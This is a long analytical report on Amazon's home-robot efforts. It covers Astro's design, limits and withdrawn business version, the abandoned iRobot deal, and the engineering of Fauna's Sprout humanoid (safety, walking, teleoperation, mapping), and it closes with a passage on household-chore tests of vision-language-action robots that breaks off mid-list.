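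In September 2022 Limp told Gurman and Day (2022), in *Amazon says a wide release of its Astro home robot is finally*, that general sale "is not a year away" and would probably come sooner. Amazon missed that forecast. It first wanted to improve how Astro mapped homes and found its way around them. Hundreds of thousands of people had asked for an invitation by then, and some were still waiting months later. PCMag joined the list in 2021 and got its invitation in early 2023, according to its review as copied in Robots Around the House's *An incredibly in-depth review of the Amazon Astro*. In mid-2024 Astro was still available only by invitation, its price had risen to $1,600, and Amazon gave no date for general sale. Qureshi reported in November 2026 that Astro never left the invitation stage.

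### How Astro worked

Astro was 44 cm tall and weighed 9.35 kg, according to Wagner's TechTalk, a guide written by an owner. It rolled on wheels and had a 10-inch touchscreen as its face. A second camera sat on a telescoping mast, which Amazon called a periscope, that rose to 107 cm above the floor, high enough to see a stove. Astro could carry items that someone placed in its bin. It had no arms, so it could show an absent owner that the oven was on but could not turn it off, as SoyaCincau's *Amazon Astro is like a robot vacuum that can't vacuum* (2021) pointed out.

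Setting up Astro took an hour or two. The owner taught it to recognize the household's faces and voices and let it explore, which could take 20 minutes or more. The owner then led it to the middle of each room and told it the room's name. Astro could then go to a room on request, follow someone around while playing music, look for a particular person to deliver a reminder, or patrol and send an alert if it saw a stranger. Autonomous patrols required the Ring subscription, which cost $20 a month after the trial. Vanian reported that without an internet connection, the robot could do little except move around and obey a few commands such as "stop".

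Navigation was the hard part. Astro's software tracked distinctive points from one camera image to the next and used their shifts to estimate how far the robot had moved. Small errors accumulate in such estimates, so the software corrected the robot's position when it recognized a place it had seen before. It then adjusted the map and the robot's estimated path together to match the camera images as closely as possible.

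Most research on this method assumes that the surroundings rarely change, as Amazon Science explained, and homes break that assumption in several ways:

- Sunlight and lamps can make the same room look quite different at noon and at night. Amazon trained neural networks on millions of pairs of images of similar scenes at different times of day, so that they would rely on features that stay the same.
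- Two parts of a house can look so alike that a robot takes one for the other.
- Wheels slip on some floors, which makes the robot's count of their turns wrong, and a bump over a threshold can overload its motion sensor. The software had to judge from moment to moment which sensors to trust.
- The map grew as the home changed, so the software had to compress it and discard parts to stay within the robot's memory.

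Moving smoothly was a separate problem, because a robot with a modest computer reacts late. Amazon Science's *The science behind Astro's graceful, responsive motion* gives the example of a robot that needs half a second to process what it sees and plan a response. At one meter per second, it travels half a meter before the new information has any effect. Astro therefore planned from a prediction of where it and the people nearby would be when the plan took effect.

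Astro used three planners to navigate. One chose a route across the whole map when Astro received a destination. Another covered the six-by-six-meter area around the robot. Ten times a second, it compared a few hundred possible paths covering the next three seconds, giving priority to progress toward the destination when the way ahead was clear and to avoiding obstacles when it was not. The third covered only a two-by-two-meter area, but it used more recent data and could slow or stop the robot if something appeared suddenly.

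Amazon's scientists wrote that Astro's sensors and computers were orders of magnitude less powerful than those on some industrial and research vehicles, but Limp told Gurman and Day that "we overbuilt the hardware". Amazon had given Astro four processors and many sensors to keep it from falling down stairs, and these parts made production more vulnerable to shortages. The two remarks are compatible because Astro had little equipment for a robot that had to cope with any home, but a lot for a household gadget. A successor with arms would need still more sensors and computing power, so Amazon will face the same conflict unless those parts have become much cheaper.

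### Trouble in real homes

Amazon's own help pages contain the fullest list of Astro's weaknesses. One warned that the robot might get stuck around clutter, flexible rugs, glass tables, shiny appliances, and floor-length windows or mirrors. *Get Ready to Welcome Astro* also ruled out sunken areas, dark glossy floors, and changes in floor level of more than 3.5 cm. Astro could map at most 3,500 square feet (325 square meters) and worked on a single floor because it could not climb stairs. Owners could keep it out of difficult areas by marking them as out of bounds.

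Some of these were faults that better software might fix. Limp described the remaining mapping errors as rare and gave the example of a room with floor-to-ceiling glass near a mirror. But rare faults affect more people as sales grow. A fault in one home in fifty would affect about 100 of 5,000 customers, few enough for a company to help individually, but 20,000 of a million. This may be why Amazon kept sales restricted even though most customers' robots seem to have found their way around.

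Astro's wheeled body could not handle stairs or some thresholds, and no software update could change that. Wagner's TechTalk reported that Astro's front wheels could not get over the edge of the floor leading into a converted garage. The robot had to start exploring again with that door closed, and then mapped every other room without trouble. These limits make the legs on Fauna's Sprout easier to understand, since a robot that can step over a threshold, and perhaps one day climb stairs, could work in more homes.

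Other complaints were about everyday reliability. Matthew Nereim, a Florida teacher interviewed by Bloomberg, said that Astro sometimes could not find its charger, responded slowly when he drove it over a cellular connection, and often got stuck near stairs while it worked out how to proceed. In the demonstration for Vanian, it was slow to respond to its name and missed its charger on the first try. One of its developers had predicted, in leaked remarks that Amazon disputed, that Astro would throw itself down the stairs, but Nereim's robot was too cautious around them.

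Reviewers still admired the engineering. The Verge's review, reposted by BusinessGhana as *Amazon Astro review too much Alexa not enough arms*, praised the way Astro moved and considered it a real robot, unlike robot vacuums. iFixit took one apart and admired the motors, the sensors and the mast, which extends like a tape measure. These reviewers used Astro in their own homes or workshops for a limited time, so they could have missed the rarer failures that worried Amazon. But their accounts suggest that bad navigation probably wasn't the main reason for Astro's small sales.

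### What people used it for

The same reviewers were much less sure why anyone would need an Astro. The Verge wrote that it did everything Amazon's smart-home products already did, "only on wheels". TechCrunch's reviewer called the robot very well thought out technically but used it mostly as a moving speaker, according to Critical Link (2022). The reviewer calculated that $1,000 would buy an Alexa device for every surface in the room, plus cameras for the rest of the house. SVC Online's *Amazon Astro review roundup* found the same opinion across the early reviews, that Astro was adorable and expensive but did not yet have a clear purpose.

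The comparison with fixed devices is a little unfair, since a camera on wheels can go where nobody thought to install one. The people who got the most out of Astro seem to have used it that way. Nereim drove it up to his dog and talked to the dog from work. The owner behind Wagner's TechTalk saved views of the oven, the sofa and the cats' favorite stand, and also put a treat dispenser costing almost $200 in the cargo bay so Astro could drive to the dogs and throw them food. Astro couldn't do anything physical for the pets without this second machine.

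Astro's most serious use was caring for an elderly relative. Tech-Enhanced Life's *Amazon Astro Robot* recommended it to families who wanted a camera they could move remotely through all the rooms of a relative's home. Amazon had promoted this use from the start, along with reminders to take medicine and a link to an emergency helpline. These families are probably a much smaller market than Amazon had in mind when it predicted a robot in every home.

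Amazon kept adding features to Astro. In September 2022 it announced that the robot would detect cats and dogs and send their owners short videos of them (Amazon, 2022). Owners would also be able to teach Astro about doors and windows by showing it each one and describing it aloud. Astro could then report that one was open when it should be closed, but none of the new features would let it close one. Amazon also planned to give software tools to students at three American universities to invent further uses, an early version of the plan to let developers find a purpose for Sprout.

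### The business version

Businesses showed more interest than Limp had expected, and in November 2023 Amazon began selling Astro for Business, a security robot for small and medium-sized companies. GeekWire reported a starting price of $2,350. The robot could patrol up to 5,000 square feet (465 square meters) at night along programmed routes. A company that wanted every feature also paid for three subscriptions: $60 a month to program patrols and receive alerts, $20 to keep video for up to 180 days, and $99 for human guards who could look through the robot's cameras and call the emergency services. Together, the subscriptions cost $179 a month, or $2,148 a year, almost as much as the robot.

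Amazon ended the program in July 2024, about eight months after launching it. The robots would stop working on September 25. Amazon refunded the full price of each one, added $300 toward a replacement, returned unused subscription fees for patrols and offered to pay for recycling. Business customers could not convert their robots into household Astros, though Amazon automatically invited them to buy one. The company would not disclose how many customers the program had.

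In an internal email, Lindo St. Angel, the vice president in charge, told staff that Amazon wanted to concentrate entirely on robots for the home, and that he was encouraged by the team's progress there. A spokesperson said no one lost a job over the decision. The explanation is plausible, since Amazon was recruiting for the team's "next-generation devices" by August 2025. But executives tend to describe the end of an unsuccessful product as a change of focus, and a business that was selling well would have been harder to close. The complicated subscriptions had drawn criticism from the beginning.

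The financial terms were generous, but customers lost a working machine on about twelve weeks' notice because Amazon could disable it remotely. Amazon also withdrew the patrol subscription from household owners who used it. Amazon still supported the household robots in November 2026, but their owners have reason to worry about how long that will last.

### The iRobot deal

While Astro was still scarce, Amazon tried to reach more homes by buying iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner is arguably the most successful home robot ever sold. It announced the $1.65 billion deal in August 2022. European Union regulators feared that Amazon, which runs one of the main stores for robot vacuums, would make it harder for iRobot's competitors to sell there. The companies gave up the deal in January 2024, and Amazon paid iRobot a $94 million termination fee.

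iRobot had been struggling against cheaper Chinese competitors and announced large job cuts the same day. It filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its vacuums.

Amazon did not abandon its purchase of iRobot for lack of interest, so the attempt is evidence that it was committed to home robots, at least until early 2024. Without the deal, Amazon had neither a robot that people already bought for a chore nor iRobot's long experience of making such machines cheaply. iRobot's later troubles are also a warning for Amazon, because people's willingness to buy robot vacuums did not save the company that had made them popular.

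### Demand, ability or commitment

The evidence on demand for Astro is weaker than either side tends to assume. Amazon received hundreds of thousands of invitation requests, but requests were free, and Limp himself was unsure how many would become sales. If there were 200,000 requests, the lowest number that fits the description, and Amazon sold 4,000 robots, then only 2 percent of the people who asked for one would have bought one. That figure does not measure demand either, because Amazon decided how many people to invite and has not disclosed how many of them declined.

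Price is the only point with any direct testimony. Nereim, who buys almost every Amazon gadget, paid $1,000 because he was excited, but he would not have paid $1,500 and thought about $700 would be right. He is only one customer, but an unusually favorable one, and reviewers also balked at the regular price. Probably many people were curious about Astro but far fewer would have paid $1,450 for it. There is almost no evidence about people who would refuse any roaming camera from Amazon, because the people Amazon is known to have invited had either asked for an invitation or already bought the business version.

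It is also hard to tell whether Astro failed because few people wanted a home robot or because it could do too little. People buy robot vacuums, so they do not object to all robots at home. They may have had little use for Astro because it could not do much that a speaker and a few cameras could not. If so, a robot that could clear a table might sell where Astro did not, and Astro's failure would be a poor guide to demand for the second robot. That robot would still have to be much more capable than Astro, and better navigation alone would not resolve the reviewers' main complaint.

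For 2022, lack of readiness is the best-supported explanation, because Amazon's devices chief gave it and the help pages are consistent with it. The years of restricted sale also support it, since a company confident in its product would normally sell it to the people on a long waiting list. The explanation is less convincing for later years. If the remaining faults were as rare as Limp suggested, Amazon could have fixed them or excluded the few unsuitable homes. Either the faults were harder to fix than he thought, or Amazon had decided that a wide release was not worth the cost. Amazon has not said which, nor has it disclosed whether it made or lost money on each robot.

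Amazon seems to have remained committed to home robots while giving up on Astro as a product for the general public. It kept the robotics staff, went on supporting the household robots and later bought Fauna, although a change of leadership in 2023 could have weakened its commitment. That year Limp left to run the space company Blue Origin, Panos Panay replaced him, and Ken Washington, who had led consumer robotics, went to the medical-device maker Medtronic. New managers are often less attached to their predecessors' projects. Giving up on Astro but staying in robotics may be a sensible way for Amazon to learn from a first version, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to buy the next one, because it does not guarantee that any particular robot will keep working.

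## How Sprout works and how far it is from a household product

Reviewers liked how Astro moved but found little for it to do, partly because it had no arms. Sprout has arms. It is the Personal Robotics Group's only publicly known hardware apart from Astro. Amazon has not said that its next home robot will resemble Sprout, so Sprout is better evidence of what the group's engineers have to work with than of what Amazon will sell.

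Most of the technical information comes from Fauna's own staff, who described the robot in January 2026, two months before Amazon bought the company. *Fauna Sprout* (Aldarondo, Pervan, Corbalan and colleagues, 2026) explains the design in detail but reports few measurements and no success rates for household tasks.

### Arms and grippers

Sprout is 107 cm tall, 45 cm wide and 21 cm deep. It has 29 powered joints, two of which move its eyebrows. A stereo camera in the head provides color and depth data, and four sensors on the trunk measure the distance to obstacles by timing reflected light.

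Each hand is a gripper that can only open and close. Aldarondo and colleagues chose this over jointed fingers because it is light, and durable enough for the robot to fall and crawl without breaking its hands. They intend Sprout to fetch objects, hand them over and interact physically with people, and they argue that reliable whole-body movement currently matters more for these tasks than dexterity. The choice is consistent with Brooks's doubts about jointed fingers, but it means that Sprout cannot yet do most of the work that he thinks would justify a humanoid.

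Software limits the force at the fingertips to 12 newtons so that the gripper is less likely to injure someone. This also limits what the robot can carry, because the gripper relies on friction to hold a smooth object between two surfaces. If each surface presses with 12 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, friction can support 2 × 0.5 × 12 = 12 newtons, or about 1.2 kg. For a wet plate with a coefficient of 0.2, the maximum would be about half a kilogram. These coefficients are illustrative, and the grippers' rubber lining should help. A bag with a handle is easier to carry because it can hang from the gripper.

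The arms have limits of their own, which depend on their position and on how long they hold the load. Fauna gives these theoretical maximums for one arm:

| Arm position | Under 10 seconds | Under 90 seconds | Indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised forward | 3.7 kg | 1.75 kg | 0.7 kg |
| Raised sideways | 5.6 kg | 2.5 kg | None |
| Elbow bent | 11.2 kg | 5.0 kg | 1.1 kg |

Sprout could therefore hold a one-liter carton of milk out in front of it for about a minute, but a full two-liter bottle for only a few seconds. The time is probably limited because motors heat up while holding a weight. With the elbow bent, the arm can support much more than the gripper can hold by friction alone, so a slippery pot might fall before the arm reached its limit. These limits may also vary with the arm's control software.

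### Three layers of safety

Fauna gave Sprout three layers of protection. The first is its body, which is light and soft and has few hot surfaces. Its motors are backdrivable, so a person can turn them by pushing a joint.

Aldarondo and colleagues cite Brooks's essay in support of the small size, which helps because a lighter robot has less kinetic energy (½*mv*²) at the same speed. At 1 meter per second, the 22.7 kg Sprout has about 11 joules, and a 70 kg humanoid has 35. Fauna's specifications do not include a top speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, so Sprout would have about 45 joules at 2 meters per second.

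Falls are more dangerous. The energy released is *mgh*, where *g* is 9.81 meters per second squared and *h* is how far the center of mass drops. Assume that the center of mass is 0.5 m above the floor in Sprout and 0.85 m in the larger robot:

- Sprout: 22.7 × 9.81 × 0.5 ≈ 111 joules
- 70 kg humanoid: 70 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 584 joules

The larger robot is about three times as heavy, but it releases more than five times the energy because it also falls farther. Both energy figures are slightly too high, since a fallen robot's center of mass is still above the floor. Sprout's 111 joules is about the energy of an 11 kg suitcase dropped from one meter. A falling Sprout is much less dangerous than a falling full-size humanoid, but it could still seriously hurt a baby on the floor.

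Soft panels reduce the force of a collision by increasing the stopping distance. The average force is the energy absorbed divided by that distance. If Sprout walked into a child standing against a wall and lost all 11 joules over one centimeter, the average force would be about 1,100 newtons. Over three centimeters, it would be less than 400. Fauna has not published the thickness of the foam, and Aldarondo and colleagues report no impact tests, so it is unclear how much protection the panels give.

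The second layer is a safety system on its own small processors, separate from the main computer. It monitors the robot and the obstacle sensors and can enforce limits even when an application on the main computer fails. This separation is especially useful because developers will often run unfinished programs on the robot. Sprout also has an emergency stop, but a walking robot needs power to stay upright, so it cannot stop as simply as a vacuum cleaner. Aldarondo and colleagues do not explain what the robot does when someone presses the button.

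Compliant control and vision-based navigation make up the third layer. Fauna trained the movement software to yield when something pushes the robot and to use little force when recovering its balance. Developers can replace this software, and Fauna supplies an example of how to run a custom walking controller. A custom controller may lack some of the original's compliance, though the robot keeps its light body and separate safety processors.

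In its launch announcement, Fauna Robotics (2026) described its robots as "safe to be around anyone from adults to children to pets", but its engineers wrote more cautiously of everyday operation "with less risk".

### Safety standards and certification

The main international standard for a robot like this in a home is ISO 13482, which Amazon mentioned in one of the group's job advertisements. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three types of machine, including the "mobile servant robot", which would probably include a household version of Sprout.

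The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is replacing this edition with *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, which covers both personal and commercial robots and considers the conditions under which they touch people. The new edition was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The testing company Intertek already refers to a 2026 edition in its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but this is only weak evidence that ISO has published it. The webinar also lists UL 3300 as a North American requirement.

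The update may not settle what counts as safe in a home. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the proposal covers identifying hazards and assessing risks in different situations, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the more complicated ways people and robots work together. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, considers this a problem. A company might follow the process correctly and still have no agreed numerical limit for what its robot does when, say, a toddler grabs its leg.

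Engineers are writing a separate standard for robots that have to balance, but ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces closed to the public and refers makers of household robots back to ISO 13482. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot parts supplier that takes part in the work, so the standard should be finished around the middle of 2028.

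Another standard, specifically for household robots, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, issued a draft in January 2026 as *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026). Amazon may therefore have to design its robot while several of the relevant rules are still changing. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered standards or cybersecurity.

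There is no public evidence that Sprout has been certified. Fauna's engineers name no safety standard in their paper, and the company mentions no certification in its launch announcement or on its product page, *Sprout Creator Edition*. Amazon's plan for an intermediate robot that could pass certification also implies that Sprout has not passed. A laboratory can use an uncertified robot because trained staff supervise it, but a family would need one that is safe without supervision.

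### Walking, kneeling and crawling

Fauna divided Sprout's movement into modes, such as standing, walking, kneeling and crawling. A state machine, which defines the permitted modes and the rules for switching between them, controls which mode the robot is in. Each mode has its own safety checks. An application can request a change of mode, but the robot switches only if it is in a suitable position.

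Each mode uses one or more policies that Fauna trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. In walking mode, for example, the robot goes through these steps:

1. An application or an operator specifies a speed, a rate of turning, a body height and positions for the arms.
2. The policy combines this command with recent readings from the joints and a motion sensor, and with its own previous outputs.
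3. It produces targets for the joints.
4. A simpler controller moves the joints toward those targets, within limits on current and power.

The simpler controller uses a standard rule called proportional-derivative control. In its basic form, the torque on a joint is *k*ₚ × (target angle − actual angle) − *k*d × joint speed. The first term works like a spring and the second like a brake. Raising *k*ₚ stiffens the spring, so the arm follows commands more precisely but is harder for a person to push away from its target. Fauna gets much of Sprout's compliance from training but faces the same tradeoff, since a robot that gives way easily is safer next to a child but worse at opening a stiff drawer.

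Changing modes is risky because each policy learned to balance in different positions. A walking policy is trained to balance with the robot's weight on its feet, so it may react badly if the robot suddenly puts a knee on the floor. Fauna therefore trained separate controllers for the transitions. These controllers imitate short movements that engineers took from animations and recordings of people. Each training attempt started from a slightly different position so that the controller would learn to handle small errors. The software can stop a transition that is heading toward an unsafe position.

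This design lets engineers improve crawling without retraining the robot to walk, and when something goes wrong, they can see which mode was active. However, the robot has only the movements that someone has built and connected. A single network trained on many tasks might be more flexible, but it would be harder to check.

The walking policy takes sensor readings only from the joints and the motion sensor. The cameras help plan a route around obstacles but do not guide individual steps. Aldarondo and colleagues list visually guided walking among the abilities they may add later, and they do not describe Sprout climbing stairs.

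In a demonstration for the Associated Press, described in the agency's report *Not ready for robots in homes?* (The Star, 2026), Sprout walked slowly but steadily over uneven ground. It nearly tripped once, when it turned sharply to avoid a person and hit its foot on a table wheel that was too low for its cameras to see. It recovered and kept walking, which showed good balance, but homes have many low objects, including toys and pets.

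### Control by headset

A person can operate Sprout's whole body through Embody, Fauna's application for Meta Quest virtual-reality headsets. The application estimates the operator's arm lengths, torso height and how far the operator can comfortably crouch, then scales the operator's movements to the robot. If the operator crouches halfway to that limit, Sprout lowers itself halfway through its own range. For the arms, the software works out where the robot's wrists should go and calculates the joint angles that would put them there.

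The operator sets the robot's posture by leaning and crouching, and the trained policy handles balance. An operator can bend down to have Sprout pick up keys or paper from the floor. Operators can also work while seated, or control only the robot's arms while it kneels.

Embody sends operators video and some haptic feedback (sensations such as vibration in the hand controllers). This slightly addresses Brooks's complaint that operators feel nothing. But Sprout's specifications list no touch sensors, so operators probably learn little from the feedback about what the grippers are touching.

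### How human corrections train the robot

While an operator works, Sprout records training data. It saves camera images 30 times a second, commands 50 times a second and the state of its joints 125 times a second. The operator marks the useful parts by pressing a button.

A well-known weakness of training a network to imitate such recordings is that they contain few examples of how to recover from a bad mistake, because a skilled operator rarely makes one. A small error takes the network into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make a larger error. If a task has 100 short steps and the network has a 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable error at each, it will finish the task only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of the time.

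Fauna's system lets people correct the robot at the point where it fails. The robot attempts a task by itself while an operator watches through the headset and pauses it when it goes wrong. The application then displays a "ghost" of the controllers in the position the robot has reached, and the operator lines up the real controllers with it so that the arms do not jerk when the operator takes over. The operator demonstrates the correct movement, and engineers add it to the training data and retrain the network. If a few rounds of this halved the chance of error at each step to 0.5 percent, the robot would finish the same task about 61 percent of the time.

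These percentages only illustrate the method. Aldarondo and colleagues describe the recording system but don't report any task that Sprout learned through it. The system may still be one of the most useful parts of the purchase for Amazon, because the group was already hiring to improve its own teleoperation tools.

### Mapping a building in small sections

A walking robot has more trouble keeping track of its position than a wheeled one, because its feet repeatedly leave the floor and sometimes slip, and its head camera shakes with every step. Fauna's software therefore combines estimates of movement from the camera, a motion sensor and the walking policy.

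Sprout combines estimates of its position using an extended Kalman filter, which gives more weight to the more reliable ones. In a simplified example, the camera data show that the robot has moved 1.00 m, with a typical error of 2 cm, and the leg data show 1.10 m, with a typical error of 4 cm. Each weight is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so the camera's estimate counts four times as much, and the result is (4 × 1.00 + 1.10) ÷ 5 = 1.02 m. Sprout updates its estimated position 50 times a second.

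The map consists of small three-dimensional cells. Each cell stores its distance to the nearest surface, positive on one side and negative on the other, so the surface lies where the distance crosses zero. Combining many measurements in each cell reduces the effect of errors in any one depth image.

As with Astro, small errors in position build up, and in one continuous map they could bend walls or draw the same doorway twice. Fauna divides the map into rigid sections called maplets. The robot starts a new maplet when it leaves the area of the last one, or when its position estimate suddenly becomes unreliable. When it recognizes a place it has visited, the software shifts and turns the maplets until they fit together. The shape inside each maplet does not change, so a position error in the hallway cannot distort the map of the kitchen.

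In Fauna's internal tests, this system outperformed RTAB-Map, an established open-source mapping program, while using about 30 percent of the computing power. It typically needs a third of one processor core. Aldarondo and colleagues do not report how accurate the maps are or describe tests in customers' homes.

Sprout plans a route on a finished map and adds obstacles to the map as it sees them. It replans the next part of the route ten times a second, the same rate as Astro. A Fauna scientist told the Associated Press that the robot plans a new path if someone steps in front of it. The map described in the paper is purely geometric, so the labeled maps in Amazon's job advertisements would be a substantial addition to Sprout's software.

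### Expression and conversation

Sprout communicates through eyebrows, colored lights, sounds and movements of its head and arms, rather than a face on a screen. Its lights spin while it processes a request, and it beeps and pulses orange when a motor gets too hot. Several behaviors can run at once, such as a nod with a matching light, but warnings override the rest.

Aldarondo and colleagues say these signals improve people's trust, but they present no study with users. The Star mentions a home video in which Cochran's two-year-old twins jump with excitement as Sprout greets them. The video shows that the robot can excite small children when they first meet it, but not whether they would still be interested a month later.

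Developers who bought the first kit had to complete Sprout's conversational assistant themselves, although Newsroom America lists holding conversations among the robot's abilities. The kit included software to detect the phrase "hey robot", turn speech into text and read a reply aloud, but developers had to connect a language model to produce the reply. They could also let that model choose from the robot's existing movements and destinations. Amazon already has Alexa+, so this may be one of the easier gaps for it to fill.

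### What the first kit included

Fauna Robotics began selling Sprout with ready-made policies for walking, kneeling, crawling and sitting. The robot could also jump, dance and wave. It came with headset control, mapping and navigation, and example programs for tasks such as steering it by voice. In *Introducing Sprout, a new humanoid development platform* (Oitzman, 2026), Cochran compares Sprout to the Apple II computer and the programming language BASIC, which let people write applications without first building a computer.

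Fauna's software diagram includes a reasoning engine, a memory and a component for social context that were not in the kit. The engineers note that they drew these only for illustration. Software for handling objects without an operator was also still to come. Fauna's claim of autonomy "out of the box" therefore fits walking to a known place much better than picking up a cup.

The public demonstrations are consistent with this. At Fauna's office in January 2026, employees and an Associated Press reporter steered Sprout with a game controller, a phone and a headset. Sprout also had enough information about the office to go on planned missions, such as checking the contents of the break-room refrigerator, though the agency did not report who opened the door. The dexterity demonstration that the agency photographed was also remotely operated. In BTA's *Friendly Humanoid*, the caption for Sprout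 getting up from the floor mentions no operator, but that alone doesn't show that the robot was acting without one.

### What users have reported

There is still little outside evidence about Sprout. Marc Theermann of Boston Dynamics told the Associated Press that a buyer can unbox Sprout and start walking it around immediately. He also said one could imagine such a robot being welcome in people's homes, "if you squint". Ludovic Righetti, a professor at New York University, said in Fauna's announcement that the smaller, safer robot gives students the confidence to experiment more boldly. NYU Tandon's *New York's Fauna Robotics Emerges from Stealth with Sprout* confirms that the university's engineering school was among the first to do research with Sprout.

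These comments support Fauna's claim that Sprout is easy to start using, but they come from two early customers speaking around the launch, not from tests. No outside group appears to have published an experiment with Sprout by early December 2026. Academic work takes time and companies such as Disney have little reason to publish theirs, so the lack of published experiments does not mean the robot performs badly. But nobody outside the company can yet tell how often Sprout falls, how long its grippers last or how well it works in an unfamiliar home.

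Fauna also does not appear to have announced a new version of the robot. The company may have improved the software privately, so the January description may understate what Sprout can do now.

### Sprout compared with Astro

Unlike Astro, Sprout has hands and legs, and its body is more expressive. The hands matter most, because they could eventually let a robot do things that a speaker and a few cameras cannot. The legs let it kneel at a coffee table and reach the floor, which is useful for picking things up even if it never climbs stairs. The more expressive body is a smaller advance, since Astro already had animated eyes.

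A family buying a robot today would still find Sprout less useful than Astro in several ways. Astro came with finished applications such as reminders and patrols, while Sprout's buyers have to build their own.

Sprout is also less convenient to keep running. Its battery lasts 3 to 3.5 hours, and the box contains a replaceable battery, a charger and a controller, according to Mehnert's description of the robot on the repair site iFixit. That list doesn't include a docking station, whereas Astro drove to its charger by itself. Fauna rates Sprout only for indoor use at 10 to 30 °C, so a home without air conditioning could be too warm for it in summer.

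Amazon can fix some of this with ordinary product engineering, but the robot's size is a harder choice. Sprout is best suited to jobs near the floor, such as putting toys away or bringing someone a dropped set of keys. A taller version could work more easily at a kitchen counter, but its energy in a fall would grow with the fourth power of its height, because both its mass and the distance it falls would increase. A 1.3 m version with the same proportions would weigh about 41 kg and fall with about 240 joules, more than twice Sprout's energy. Amazon would have to offset the extra energy with lighter materials or better protection, or find enough useful work for a small robot.

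## Whether robots can do housework unaided

Fauna has published no success rates for household chores, but several companies that make rival robots have. In the fall of 2026, one of those robots folded laundry in 20 unfamiliar homes with very little human help. Another succeeded in slightly more than half of its attempts at tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. Neither trial included cooking or cleaning a whole kitchen, which are much harder.

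### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

Many of the most capable household robots run on vision-language-action models. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one that their company, Physical Intelligence, built to clean kitchens and bedrooms. They trained it roughly as follows:

1. They started with a vision-language model, a neural network that had already learned from pictures and text on the web. Such a network can connect the word "plate" with a picture of a plate before it has ever controlled a robot.
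2. They collected recordings of robots at work. Each example contained the camera images and joint positions at one moment (*o*), an instruction in words (*ℓ*) and the robot's movements just afterwards (*a*).
3. They adjusted the network to maximize the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*). Here π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) is the probability that the network gives to the recorded movements, given the images and the instruction. In plain terms, the network learned to imitate the recordings.
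4. They trained it further on the most relevant data, which included sessions in which a person talked the robot through a chore one step at a time.

Recordings from homes are scarce. Black and colleagues had only about 400 hours from mobile robots in real homes, and 97.6 percent of the examples in the main round of training came from elsewhere, such as stationary robot arms, laboratories and captioned pictures from the web. Their experiments showed that their model needed this mixture to work well in new homes. Engineers can therefore make up for some of the shortage with data from other sources.

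When the robot is working, the model makes decisions at two levels. Given the instruction "clean the kitchen", it first produces a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements for that subtask. If *ℓ̂* is the subtask, the calculation is:

π(*a*, *ℓ̂* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ̂*) × π(*ℓ̂* | *o*, *ℓ*)

The term for the movements depends only on the subtask and what the robot senses, not on the original instruction *ℓ*. A robot may therefore choose the right subtask but drop the plate, or choose the wrong one and skillfully put the plate in the wrong cupboard.

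The model also produces movements in short batches. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system from November 2026 in which the model plans 50 small steps at a time and the robot carries out 32 of them before the model receives new images. If a cup starts to slip early in a batch, the model cannot change its plan until the next one.

A robot with legs needs another layer for balance. The robot maker Figure uses a network it trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and in simulation, according to its *Introducing Helix 02*. Sprout's walking policies do a similar job, so Amazon could in principle put a vision-language-action model on top of them.

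### Why an unfamiliar home is harder than a laboratory

A network that learns by imitation works best in situations that resemble the recordings it was trained on. Engineers can use the same table, lamps and towels every day in a laboratory, but all of these change in a new home. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 gives the example of making a bed, where a movement that worked elsewhere can fail because of a different mattress height, a narrower gap beside the wall or a hanging corner of the quilt (爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026)).

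Some abilities carry over to new homes more easily than others. Black and colleagues write that a robot can readily pick up a new plate if it was trained on enough plates in enough places. It may have more trouble adapting a skill or using familiar skills in a new order. It also needs some general knowledge to tell which drawer is for cutlery, or which object on the counter is the drying rack.

The contents of a home also change after the robot arrives. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that owners will not want to retrain a robot whenever they buy new pans or a different duvet. Loading a nearly full dishwasher is a different problem from loading an empty one, and dried food is harder to remove than fresh. They regard coping with new places and objects as the main bottleneck for household robots, and advise readers not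 to assume a robot can do this unless its makers have demonstrated it.

*HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation study, found that planning gets worse in new homes too. Gemma, a language model from Google, directed a robot through household tasks in one main house and then in ten others. It completed 11 tasks in the main house but failed nine of them in at least one other home. A scripted program had completed the same tasks in the same homes, so they were possible. Testing Gemma only in the main house would have greatly overstated its reliability.

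### Tests in homes the robots had never entered

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on a robot in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, picked clothes up off the floor and made beds, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. According to Rivière and Denain, the company had trained the model on data from around 104 homes. In new surroundings, it performed nearly as well as a comparison model trained in the test environments, although the robot often failed on its first try. A successor, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Physical Intelligence reports 95 percent success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75 percent for harder items such as jeans.

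Figure ran a larger test in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its humanoid, Figure 03, with a new model called Helix 2.5. It gave the robot three chores and counted each attempt as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a Chinese account of the company's report, describes what that meant:

- To tidy the living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys.
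- To fold a towel, it had to fold it completely and put it in a basket.
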